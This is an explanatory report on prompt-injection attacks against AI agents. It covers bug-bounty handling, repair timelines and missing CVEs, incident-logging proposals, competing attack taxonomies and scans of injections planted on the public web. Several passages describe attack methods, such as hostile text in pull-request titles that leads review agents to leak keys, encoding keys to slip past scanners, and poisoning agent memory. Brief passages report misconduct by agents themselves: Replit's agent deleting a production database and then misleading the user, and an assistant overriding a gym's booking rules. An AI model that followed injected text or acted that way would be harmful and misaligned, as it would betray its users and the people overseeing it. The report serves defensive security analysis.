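The email was a prompt injection, but running untrusted text as code in order to read it is a much older programming mistake. Salt Labs showed that a stranger's code could run in Manus's environment, but did not use such code to steal a user's data. It reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such findings, and says the attack no longer works.

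## What happens after a flaw in an agent is reported?

Salt Labs sent its Manus finding to a bug bounty programme, as many researchers do. The vendor's staff triage such reports by trying to reproduce the attack, deciding whether it breaks a rule that the product should enforce, and rating its severity. If they accept a report, the vendor normally fixes the flaw and pays the finder, and may publish an advisory with a CVE number so that customers know to update. Companies developed this procedure for software in which a flaw sits in a definite place and the same input gives the same result, but a prompt injection flaw often has no definite place and gives varying results for the same input.

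### Three bounties and no advisory

In October 2025 the security engineer Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes to a software project for security problems. The tool runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically when something happens in a project. Guan (2026) explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that the tool copied the title of each proposed change into the model's input, and that its agent could run commands on a machine that held the project's keys. A stranger could therefore put instructions in a title to make the agent reveal the keys, then read them in its posted review.

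Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then made similar attacks work on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Not every project was exposed. By default, GitHub Actions withholds keys from changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a project, although some projects override this. The Copilot attack also worked only if someone at the project assigned the attacker's bug report to Copilot.

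The three companies handled the reports differently. Guan first showed Anthropic only that his method could run a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether it could steal anything sensitive, and he showed that it could. Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100 in November (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Google paid $1,337.

GitHub at first closed the report, saying that the problem was a known issue that posed no significant risk and that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, which showed that GitHub had built a filter to keep keys away from the agent's commands. The attack had bypassed that filter. GitHub reopened the report, described the flaw as a known "architectural limitation" and paid $500 in March 2026.

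A hundred dollars is very little for a flaw that Anthropic itself rated critical. Anthropic explained that it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection, and its documentation now recommends using the tool only on trusted changes. This warning is clear, but it rules out much of the work an open-source project might want an automatic security reviewer to do.

When Lyons published the story in April 2026, none of the three companies had issued a CVE number or a public advisory. Guan said he knew some users had pinned a vulnerable version of a tool. Those users had little reason to reread the documentation, so they might never learn of the problem.

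### How long repairs take

Researchers and vendors have documented the dates for several of the flaws in earlier sections:

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Days to fix | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForger (ChatGPT) | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 | 49 |
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Code, DNS leak | 26 May 2025 | by 6 June 2025 | August 2025 | at most 11 | over 60 |
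| GitHub Copilot, approval setting | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | by 13 August 2025 | 44 | at most 45 |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 | about 50 | 92 |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 81 | 104 |

EchoLeak took longer than any of these, roughly four months from report to fix, but the public record gives only the months.

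The quickest repair was OpenAI's fix for AgentForger, which only removed part of a link. Publicity may have contributed to Slack's repair, since Slack had rejected PromptArmor's report the day before PromptArmor published it.

The "fixed" column somewhat overstates the vendors' success. Marzuk bypassed Microsoft's fix for the Copilot setting, and ZombieAgent bypassed OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. If ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent are counted as one problem, OpenAI took 181 days, from June to December 2025, to close the leak.

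An average of these six cases would be misleading, because they are all flaws that outside researchers chose to write about, in well-known products, with vendors that eventually acted. A report that a vendor ignores has no repair date, so it can't appear in a table like this one. Rehberger had several ignored reports in 2025. Flaws that a company's own staff find and fix mostly never become public.

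### Why so many flaws have no CVE number

Many agents run on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor can fix a flaw without customers doing anything, so the flaw often gets no CVE number. Microsoft has promised to issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services anyway, but that promise doesn't cover other vendors. Amazon fixed the DNS leak in Amazon Q Developer without issuing a number, while Anthropic issued one for the same attack on Claude Code.

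This can't explain the missing CVE numbers for the Claude and Gemini tools that Guan attacked, because customers run those tools in their own projects and choose which version to use. The numbers are probably missing because of how the companies saw the flaw. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions and the version that fixes them, so a vendor that regards the behaviour as intended, or as a known limit of the design, has no fixed version to list. The Claude Code leak was easier to record because Anthropic could identify an overly broad list of permitted commands and a release that corrected it.

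Some weaknesses also lie in a model that many products share. Rehberger found that Google's Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters, and he first reported this when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Google has not addressed the problem in the model, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, so every application built on Gemini inherits it. Reporting it separately for each application does not fix the underlying flaw.

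It is hard to estimate what share of agent flaws never receive a CVE number. OWASP (2026) listed eight major AI security incidents from 1 January to 11 April 2026, and reportedly only one had a CVE number. Even if that count is right, it is weak evidence, because OWASP states that the list is not meant to be exhaustive. Incidents also do not always involve a flaw that a vendor could number, since someone can do great damage by misusing a stolen password or a badly configured agent.

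Many flaws in AI software have received CVE numbers. The security company Expel tracked 161 for the automation tool n8n, 121 for Langflow and 82 for LangChain, both used to build agents, and 50 for Claude. The CVE system was made for software that customers install themselves, as they can with most of these products.

Customers may not hear about a flaw even after it gets a number. Companies rely on scanners to find vulnerable software on their machines, and Expel looked up whether scanner companies had published checks for the most exploited flaws in each tool. Coverage was 100% for Langflow, 44% for Claude and 22% for Hugging Face. The true figures may be higher because one scanner company, Qualys, rarely publishes its identifiers.

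### Google Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, on 18 November 2025, according to the security firm Mindgard. Google had based the editor on Windsurf, after paying about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its code. Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf that May, before the deal, and published them in August. He tested Antigravity to see whether Google had fixed them.

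Within a week of Antigravity's launch, Rehberger described five weaknesses in it. By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without asking the user. Antigravity also followed invisible instructions and never asked for approval before using a tool from an MCP server. It could leak a developer's secrets in two ways, by opening a web address or by displaying an image. Rehberger combined some of these weaknesses in a demonstration in which hidden text in a project-management ticket led the agent to run an attacker's program.

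Others reported similar problems. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows that instructions in an online programming guide could make Antigravity's browser agent steal credentials and code, and describes Google's approach as a disclaimer about the risk. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), a post on the blog deadbits.ai, describes another report, which Google rejected as outside the scope of its bounty programme, calling the problem expected behaviour or a known issue.

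Once the reports started to arrive, Google set up a public page of known issues. Willison noted on 25 November that the page listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the browser agent. Google said it was working on fixes but would not pay for further reports of these issues.

There is a reasonable case for such a page, since a company gains little by paying for repeated reports of the same weakness and a public warning helps users. But the label covered very different problems. No company knows how to make a model ignore every hostile instruction, whereas adding an approval prompt for MCP tools is routine work. Rehberger thought such changes were "relatively simple bug fixes", and guessed that Google's security team had been unprepared for the launch.

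Rejecting a report also weakens coordinated disclosure, because a researcher has less reason to delay publication once the vendor has called the behaviour expected. A deadbits.ai post disclosed the details because Google had ruled the report out of scope. Rehberger also published, but withheld the attack text.

A later report went differently. Pillar Security found a way to run code in Antigravity even in Secure Mode, which restricts what the agent can do, because one kind of tool call never passed through the restriction. Pillar reported this on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. This attack also began with prompt injection. The difference seems to be that Pillar could point to a specific safeguard that had failed, much as Guan did when GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report. A researcher who shows only that the model followed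 injected instructions is more likely to be told that this is a known issue.

### Why rewording can defeat a fix

A correct check on a file path works on every path the program receives, but no equivalent check exists for hostile text given to a model. Training the model on a reported attack or adding a filter for it makes the model less likely to follow similar text, but the same request can take any number of forms. The vendor can confirm that the researcher's example no longer works, but this does not show that other versions of the attack will fail.

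In Rehberger's tests of Antigravity, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to download and run a program from the internet, but after some experiments he had a version of the attack that worked on each. He regards a model's refusals as suggestions, not as a security boundary.

The repairs that followed Guan's reports have the same weakness. Google added more warnings to Gemini's instructions but left the agent with the same tools, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used to read the keys. Guan pointed out that another ordinary command reads the same information, though he did not attempt a full attack on the repaired tool.

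GitHub's Copilot agent already had three further layers of protection, but each covered only part of the problem. A filter removed keys from the commands the agent ran, but other programs on the same machine still had them. A scanner looked for keys by their first characters, so it missed keys that the agent had encoded. A firewall limited which sites the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub, where the attacker could download the result.

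Removing a tool or key from an agent stops attackers from misusing it through that agent, however they word their requests. Guan recommends listing the few tools each agent may use, rather than the ones it may not. An agent that summarises bug reports, for example, does not need a key that can change the project. Willison similarly advises people who use coding agents to give the agents only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does little harm. Both measures limit the damage but do not fix the cause, because the model can still follow an attacker's instructions.

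### What a report on a real incident should record

The reports so far concerned attacks that researchers staged, so the finder knew what had happened, but the victim of a real attack has to work it out. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered comments from 23 experts in universities and industry on what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Each expert commented within their own field and did not necessarily endorse the whole, so the result is a proposal rather than a consensus.

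The main difficulty is that an agent does its work over many steps. With a simple AI system, one input and one output may be enough to explain a failure. For an agent, Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of the entire course of events:

- all messages between user and agent, and the reasoning the model produced along the way
- the origin or version of any outside data, and everything the agent read or changed
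- every tool the agent called, with the inputs and the replies, and anything it did to the operating system
- whose identity and permissions the agent was using, and which person or agent had given it the task
- in systems with several agents, which ones ran and what they sent one another.

They also ask for both what the designers allowed and what happened. An agent may have 20 tools and use only two during the incident. Its designers may have let it act alone, while a person approved the step that caused the incident. Without both kinds of information, an investigator can't tell whether the design was too permissive or somebody made a bad decision within it.

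Tracing memory poisoning requires a long record, because the hostile document may appear and disappear weeks before the agent does any harm. Only a log of what wrote to memory connects the two. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which companies must keep for at least six months, but it doesn't specify entries for tool calls or changes to memory. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attack planted gradually may go unnoticed for longer than six months.

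The Act's duty to report serious incidents has a larger gap because it depends on harm, such as injury or damage to property. A company that discovers an attacker has controlled its agent may have nothing to report under that duty if no such harm followed. The duty would not cover EchoLeak or the Copilot settings flaw unless someone used them to cause such harm.

Fuller reports would also bring risks. The proposed record includes private messages and the tokens that an agent uses to log in, which would be valuable to a thief. An attacker might target a company just to force it to disclose secrets in its report, and a compromised agent might alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part it should disclose, and leave open which entries should be compulsory. They suggest European aviation as a model, where reporting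 is mandatory for some events but the authorities remove names and avoid punishing the people who report.

### Finding where the attack came in

Even good logs may not be enough to show what caused an incident. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) follows an analyst investigating GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that collects material on a question and writes a report. A user complains that one report contains false information. The model may have made it up, somebody may have tampered with a web page, or one of the user's own documents, which can number in the hundreds, may have been poisoned.

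The log recorded the agent's research plan, the pages it visited and its requests to the model. This was enough for the analyst to rule out the first two explanations. But the log did not record which line of the program had read in the bad file, and the analyst needed that to find the file.

An automatic analysis of the source code found 1,895 calls through which outside content could have entered. The analyst matched messages in the log to the lines of code that printed them, and discarded the calls that could not have led to those lines. That left 1,518 calls, about four-fifths of the total.

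Checking one candidate can take several steps. The line responsible for the flaw only called a "loader." To learn that the loader read documents from the user's collection, the analyst had to find where the program created it, look at the versions for PDF, text and web files, and use the name of the surrounding function as a clue. Checking all 1,518 candidates this way would take hours.

Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to shorten the search. It groups code by the kind of source it handles, separating code that reads stored documents and memory from code that reads web pages. Developers supply a few labels and Origin works out the rest. The analyst can then retrieve only the calls that read stored documents. For each of eight attacks on five applications, Origin narrowed the search to the single correct candidate. It reduced the amount to inspect by 64% to 94% compared with a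 complete map of how data moved through the program.

Once developers find the call, they can trace it to the poisoned file only if the program logged what the call read. Otherwise they learn where to add a log entry, which will help only with later attacks. Origin also needs the source code, so customers of a closed product could not use it themselves. Cai and colleagues designed it for applications in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. They exclude agents in which the model chooses each step as it goes, which include most of the coding and browser agents that researchers broke into in 2025 and 2026.

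## How did the field agree on names and categories for these attacks?

Reports on agent attacks are hard to compare unless they use the same terms. The most widely shared terms come from OWASP, an open community of security practitioners best known for its list of the main risks in web applications. In 2023, OWASP published a list of risks for applications built on language models. It revised that list for 2025 and added a separate one for agents in December 2025. Microsoft, MITRE, Google DeepMind and several academic groups have drawn up their own schemes. These schemes give largely the same explanation of why prompt injection works, but they categorize the attacks differently, and only some include jailbreaking among them.

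### Two OWASP lists

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) reproduces the 2025 version of OWASP's language-model list, which starts with prompt injection, both direct and indirect. Other entries cover leaks of sensitive information, poisoned training data and software that uses a model's output without checking it. The list covers agents mainly under "excessive agency", an entry about models that act through tools. OWASP later decided that agents needed more detailed treatment.

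The first categories came before most of the attacks that now have names. The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023. OWASP published its first list within months. *The Promptware Kill Chain* collects 36 prominent attacks and studies, only three of which date from 2023.

OWASP published a taxonomy of threats to agents in February 2025, before the EchoLeak exploit became public in June. Aim had reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January. OWASP later used it as the example for the first entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025.

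John Sotiropoulos chaired the work on the agentic list, with Keren Katz of the security company Tenable and Ron Del Rosario. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. The expert board that reviewed the list included Michael Bargury of Zenity and members from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Many contributors work for companies that sell protection for agents, and several of those companies praised the list in OWASP's press release. These ties give some contributors a commercial reason to prefer a long list of dangers, though they don't make the categories wrong.

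The examples below come from the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | The agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent holds or inherits more authority than its task needs | None named |
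| Agentic supply chain | An outside tool, plugin or agent is malicious or compromised | GitHub MCP leak |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text affects the agent's later work | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges or alters messages between agents | None named |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | None named |
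| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure | None named |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and may conceal it | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these ten categories "are not theoretical risks", but they name an incident for only six. For the other four, Sotiropoulos uses invented scenarios in his slides. In one, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and the agents that depend on it shut down the network. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for goal hijacking or code execution.

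The GitHub leak is an odd example of a supply chain problem, because in Invariant's demonstration the tool was GitHub's own and worked as intended. The hostile text came from a public bug report, so "goal hijack" would describe the leak at least as well. The Replit example involved no attacker. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. The list therefore covers accidents as well as attacks, which makes it useful to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent but less useful for counting attacks.

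The names took time to settle. OWASP's press release called the first category on its list "Agent Behavior Hijacking", the announcement by the list's leaders called it "Agent Goal Hijack", and the slides a month later used both. Each category has a code, from ASI01 to ASI10, which is a safer way to refer to it.

### What the other schemes are for

OWASP's lists are mainly for people who build or buy an application and need to know what to guard against. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's purpose, such as getting in or stealing data, and includes case studies of incidents and research demonstrations. A security team can use it to work through how an attack on its system might unfold and check which steps it would detect.

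Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. It covers both security failures and safety failures, which can happen without an attacker, and separates problems that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's taxonomy refers to the one OWASP published in February, so the two were not entirely independent.

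*The Promptware Kill Chain* is concerned with the order of events. Security teams use "kill chain" for the sequence of steps in an attack, any of which a defender may be able to interrupt. The paper's authors, who include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi of the Morris II study, think "prompt injection" has become too loose a label for attacks that now resemble malware. They propose "promptware" for prompts that work like malware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

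1. Initial access: hostile text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak makes the model do something it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model find out what data and tools it has.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive in the agent's memory, or in a document it will retrieve again.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker.
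6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, runs a program or does some other harm.

An attacker can skip stages or combine them. The scheme is useful because a company that can't stop every injection may still be able to stop the agent from saving instructions or fetching new ones. OpenAI tried this kind of defence when it sought to keep ChatGPT's memory separate from connected services, but Radware got around it.

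The paper also argues that attacks have grown from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five, but the authors chose prominent cases, so their sample can't show what a typical attack was like. The paper says that no 2023 attack included persistence, command and control or lateral movement, but Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated all three on a mock assistant early that year. It leaves out those demonstrations and counts only the study's attacks on Bing Chat and plugins, although it includes Morris II, which also ran on a system its makers had built. The abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while the introduction gives at least 15. The paper's table of incidents supports the higher figure.

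Google DeepMind's scheme, published in 2026, starts from the web pages and documents an agent visits. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, use "trap" for content that somebody has designed to mislead or exploit a visiting agent. They sort traps into six classes by what each one targets:

- what the agent perceives
- how it reasons
- what it remembers and learns
- what it does
- how groups of agents behave together
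- the person supervising it.

The class of traps aimed at an agent's reasoning extends beyond prompt injection, because these traps need not contain any instructions. For example, a page might repeatedly call a product "the industry-standard solution" so that an agent comparing products favours it. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss this. Ordinary advertising does the same thing, so it is hard to say when it becomes an attack.

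The evidence for the six classes of traps is uneven. For traps aimed at perception, Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 web pages, in which instructions hidden in the pages' code changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. They describe the traps for groups of agents and for human supervisors as more theoretical. The paper is a better guide than Franklin's less cautious post on X, where he wrote that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*.

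### Why the lethal trifecta caught on

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent with private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Users can check an agent for this "lethal trifecta" in a minute and protect themselves by removing any one of the three.

He published it on 16 June 2025, five days after Aim published EchoLeak and a few weeks after the GitHub leak, and both attacks fitted the description. Vendors had usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route the data took out, but MCP now let users combine tools from different makers, and no single vendor was responsible for the combination. Users therefore needed a rule they could apply without knowing how a model works, and this gave them one.

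Willison also wanted to fix a problem with his earlier term, "prompt injection." Developers who confused it with jailbreaking had dismissed it as an embarrassment for the model's maker. "Lethal trifecta" is harder to misunderstand because people hearing it for the first time have to ask what the three things are.

Other writers soon adopted the idea. *The Promptware Kill Chain* uses it to state the conditions for data theft, and the idea also influenced a later design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Its meaning has started to shift. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites work in which the third element is the ability to take external action. This is broader than Willison's wording, which covers only communication, because it would include acts such as deleting a customer's files.

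Willison's original test covers only one serious risk, data theft. An agent that passes because it has no way to send data out can still destroy files or give harmful advice. ChatGPT, for example, gave harmful advice after Radware altered a user's stored medical history.

Some people have also objected to the word "lethal", since stealing data does not normally kill anybody. The word can seem careless to people who worry that advanced AI could cause deaths on a large scale. The usual answer is that "lethal" in security can mean fatal to a system's protection, and Willison's definition clearly refers to data theft. The objection to the name is still fair, because a reader who sees only the name could easily expect something worse.

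### EchoLeak in three schemes

EchoLeak shows how much depends on the scheme, because OWASP, the promptware paper and Google DeepMind's researchers have all classified it.

OWASP classifies EchoLeak as agent goal hijack. The category covers the central failure, that Copilot followed a stranger's instructions instead of working for the employee, but not how the data got out. In his slides, Sotiropoulos illustrates it with an "EchoLeak variant" in which Copilot sends earlier emails and attachments to an outsider, but in the real attack the data left in the web address of an image. OWASP's older list describes that part better, under "improper output handling", because Copilot's software failed to remove the image from the answer. This was the easiest part of EchoLeak to fix, and a developer who consulted only the newer list could miss it.

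*The Promptware Kill Chain* assigns EchoLeak four of its seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and data theft. Unlike the OWASP label, the persistence stage reflects the fact that the email stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it again whenever the employee asked a relevant question. The privilege escalation stage is less convincing. The paper defines it as jailbreaking, but the entry for EchoLeak refers only to Copilot automatically mixing retrieved text into its input, which is how Copilot normally works. Aim didn't need to make the model break a safety rule. Without that stage, EchoLeak would have three, the same number as the 2023 Bing Chat attacks in the paper.

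Franklin and colleagues discuss EchoLeak as a data exfiltration trap, which belongs to their class of traps aimed at an agent's actions. They treat such traps as a confused deputy problem, which highlights how an attack combines a stranger's text with an agent's privileged access. The category is reasonable, but their summary would mislead readers about the fault because it says the stolen data went to an "attacker-controlled Teams endpoint". The Teams function belonged to Microsoft, and the attack worked because the browser trusted it.

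### One threat or a family?

Most of these schemes treat prompt injection as a single kind of attack, with direct and indirect forms. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, argue that it is a family. Several of them work at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products. They classify each indirect injection by nine questions, each with two possible answers:

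- Does the text come from a source the system trusts?
- Is the attack in one piece, or spread over several?
- Can the user see the text?
- Could a person understand it without decoding or translating it?
- Does it wait for a condition, such as a particular request from the user?
- Is it meant to change the agent's memory or settings?
- Is it on the same subject as the user's task?
- Does it change which actions the agent takes, or only the content of those actions?
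- Is it meant to leave the user's own task completed?

This gives 512 possible combinations. Some answers depend on the user and the system, so the hostile text alone is not enough to classify an attack. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that sends the report has followed an injected instruction if the user asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

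Real attacks differ in these ways. The attack behind the GitHub leak matched the subject of the user's request, had no trigger condition and made the agent take extra actions. In an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the hostile text was in an ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary had helped. Whether the user's reply was positive or negative, Copilot then saved a malicious instruction to its memory, which affected later conversations. Limiting what untrusted text can do during a task would help against the GitHub leak. Defending against the Copilot attack also requires controlling what enters memory, because the saved instruction may later look like trusted guidance.

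Unlike the other three schemes, the nine questions also show that EchoLeak changed only content, as Chang and colleagues define it, because Copilot still only wrote an answer. A safeguard that checked which tools the agent had called would probably have found nothing wrong.

Chang and colleagues included a question only if the answer affects which defences work, so it is not surprising that they found a family this way. They also tested the idea more directly by running 40 cases from AgentDojo, the test suite with simulated workplaces, on a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the attacks succeeded. They then had another model rewrite the cases so that each injection waited for a condition, stayed on the user's subject and changed only content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded. When they added defences to the agent one at a time, the success rate ranged from 2.5% to 20%.

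The test was small, with forty cases on one model, and it can't show which of the three properties mattered because all three changed together. It does show that a perfect score against one sort of injection doesn't rule out a weakness to another. Existing test suites could miss such weaknesses. Chang and colleagues examined nine suites and considered all 144 pairings of two answers to different questions. Together, the suites missed 19 of these pairings, about 13%. They missed 15 of the 36 pairings of less common properties, such as hidden text that also alters memory.

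"Prompt injection" is therefore a good name for the weakness that all these attacks share, but it is too broad for a claim about protection. A company that says its product resists prompt injection should say which kinds it has tested. Even the narrower labels require judgement. Chang and colleagues treat booking a flight and booking a hotel as different subjects, but another team could reasonably treat both as travel.

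### What governments adopted

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agents from six security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consult up-to-date lists of risks, such as OWASP's project and MITRE ATLAS, when they plan for attacks. This gives the shared vocabulary official support, but organisations are not required to use it. Some companies were also moving towards this vocabulary. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, includes OWASP's agentic categories in its AI governance framework (*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

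The agencies did not organise their own guidance by either scheme. They use five groups of risk:

- privilege, where an agent has too much access
- design and configuration, such as permissions checked only once
- behaviour, including both manipulation by attackers and an agent's own bad shortcuts
- structure, where faults spread between connected agents and tools
- accountability, where nobody can tell which agent or person caused an action.

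The guidance introduces prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and discusses it again under behaviour, but does not make it one of the five categories. This fits the agencies' view that organisations should manage agents within ordinary cyber security rather than as a separate discipline. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Managers can follow this advice without being able to distinguish between types of injection.

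The agencies' categories also cover incidents that involve no attack. In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited this as an example of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", one of the behaviour risks in the guidance. The closest OWASP category is probably "rogue agents", though that name seems too strong for this incident.

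### Where agreement stops

The clearest disagreement is about jailbreaking. OWASP classifies it as a form of prompt injection, Willison does not, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats it as the second stage of an attack that begins with injection. Two companies could therefore follow recognised definitions and still report different numbers of prompt injections from the same incidents.

Some researchers also think the vocabulary leaves out an important problem. Tallam describes three agents working on one request. Two retrieve data they are allowed to see, and the third combines the results for a user who may not be allowed to see them together. This involves no injection, so even a model that never followed instructions in untrusted text would make the same mistake. Tallam is right that this is a separate problem, although OWASP's category for identity and privilege abuse already covers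 part of it.

Names also change as people repeat them. Tallam lists "tool misuse induction" and "goal hijacking" among Google DeepMind's six classes, but both are closer to OWASP's categories than to anything in DeepMind's own list. New names also keep appearing. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026) uses its title as the name for attacks through an agent's memory, which most others call memory poisoning. Its main case study is EchoLeak, which did not alter Copilot's memory.

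No scheme has become the standard for recording incidents. Anyone who wants to count attacks by type has to choose one scheme and reclassify every case from the original reports, because totals from different schemes can't be added together.

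## Have real attackers used these methods, and how exposed are deployed agents?

Real attackers have used some of these methods, but much less often than the number of published flaws might suggest. People have planted thousands of hidden instructions on web pages, mostly as jokes or to annoy companies that copy their text. Criminals advertise tools for writing injections. Attackers have also slipped hostile code into coding agents and related packages. In one case, a February 2026 release of the coding agent Cline, they probably got in through an AI agent. Confirmed harm from prompt injection is still rare. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 72 incidents up to October 2026 in which an agent did real damage, and attributed only two to prompt injection.

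Reports on this subject often mix four kinds of evidence. A vulnerable product is one a researcher has broken into under test conditions, as Aim did with Copilot. A planted attack is hostile text left where an agent might read it, even if none does. In a successful compromise, the attacker gains control of a system or obtains its secrets. Measured harm means somebody can say what the attacker stole or destroyed.

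*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) lists two software vulnerabilities, a malicious package and an espionage campaign together as incidents "in production". A vulnerability shows only that a product had a flaw. The espionage campaign was real, but the paper's phrase "hijacked coding agents" is misleading because, by Anthropic's account, the spies were running Claude Code themselves rather than taking over someone else's agent.

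### Instructions planted on the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first looked for typical phrases, then had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it.

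Some of the remaining injections were jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone of voice. In others, site owners tried to get AI summaries to include useful context or recommend their business. One site owner tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were designed to obtain private data, and several contained commands to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It found few attacks that used the better techniques researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used them at scale.

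Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is reasonable evidence of growing interest, though three months is a short period and each version covers a somewhat different set of pages. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the figure doesn't show how large the problem is.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the totals that Google left out. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million.

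Adding cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. About half of all matches were false. In the Common Crawl data alone, the share was 57%, which is probably a better guide for anyone planning to scan ordinary web pages.

Most of the injections had aims other than theft. The largest group, 8,469, were meant to make a model produce useless output, such as a string of random numbers. Another 4,093 were objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose AI bots, for instance by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Only 13, on ten hosts, were meant to obtain private data. Site owners wrote four-fifths of the Common Crawl cases. Khodayari and colleagues class the requests for useless output as offensive, but these mostly target programs that copy websites,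 so many of the people who wrote them probably saw them as self-defence.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Many were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. Software that passes the server's whole response to a model might include these hidden injections.

The researchers tested the planted text in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The trials tested only summaries, so they can't show how often an agent with tools would have taken a more harmful action.

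Both scans also have a large gap because they cover only archived public web pages, not emails or calendar invitations. EchoLeak began with an email, and the theft of Gemini users' calendar data began with an invitation. A criminal who wants one company's files has little reason to publish the attack on a website.

### Live cases and what their authors wanted

Security companies have collected individual examples. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published twelve in March 2026. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint, described ten more, including one from a site already on Unit 42's list.

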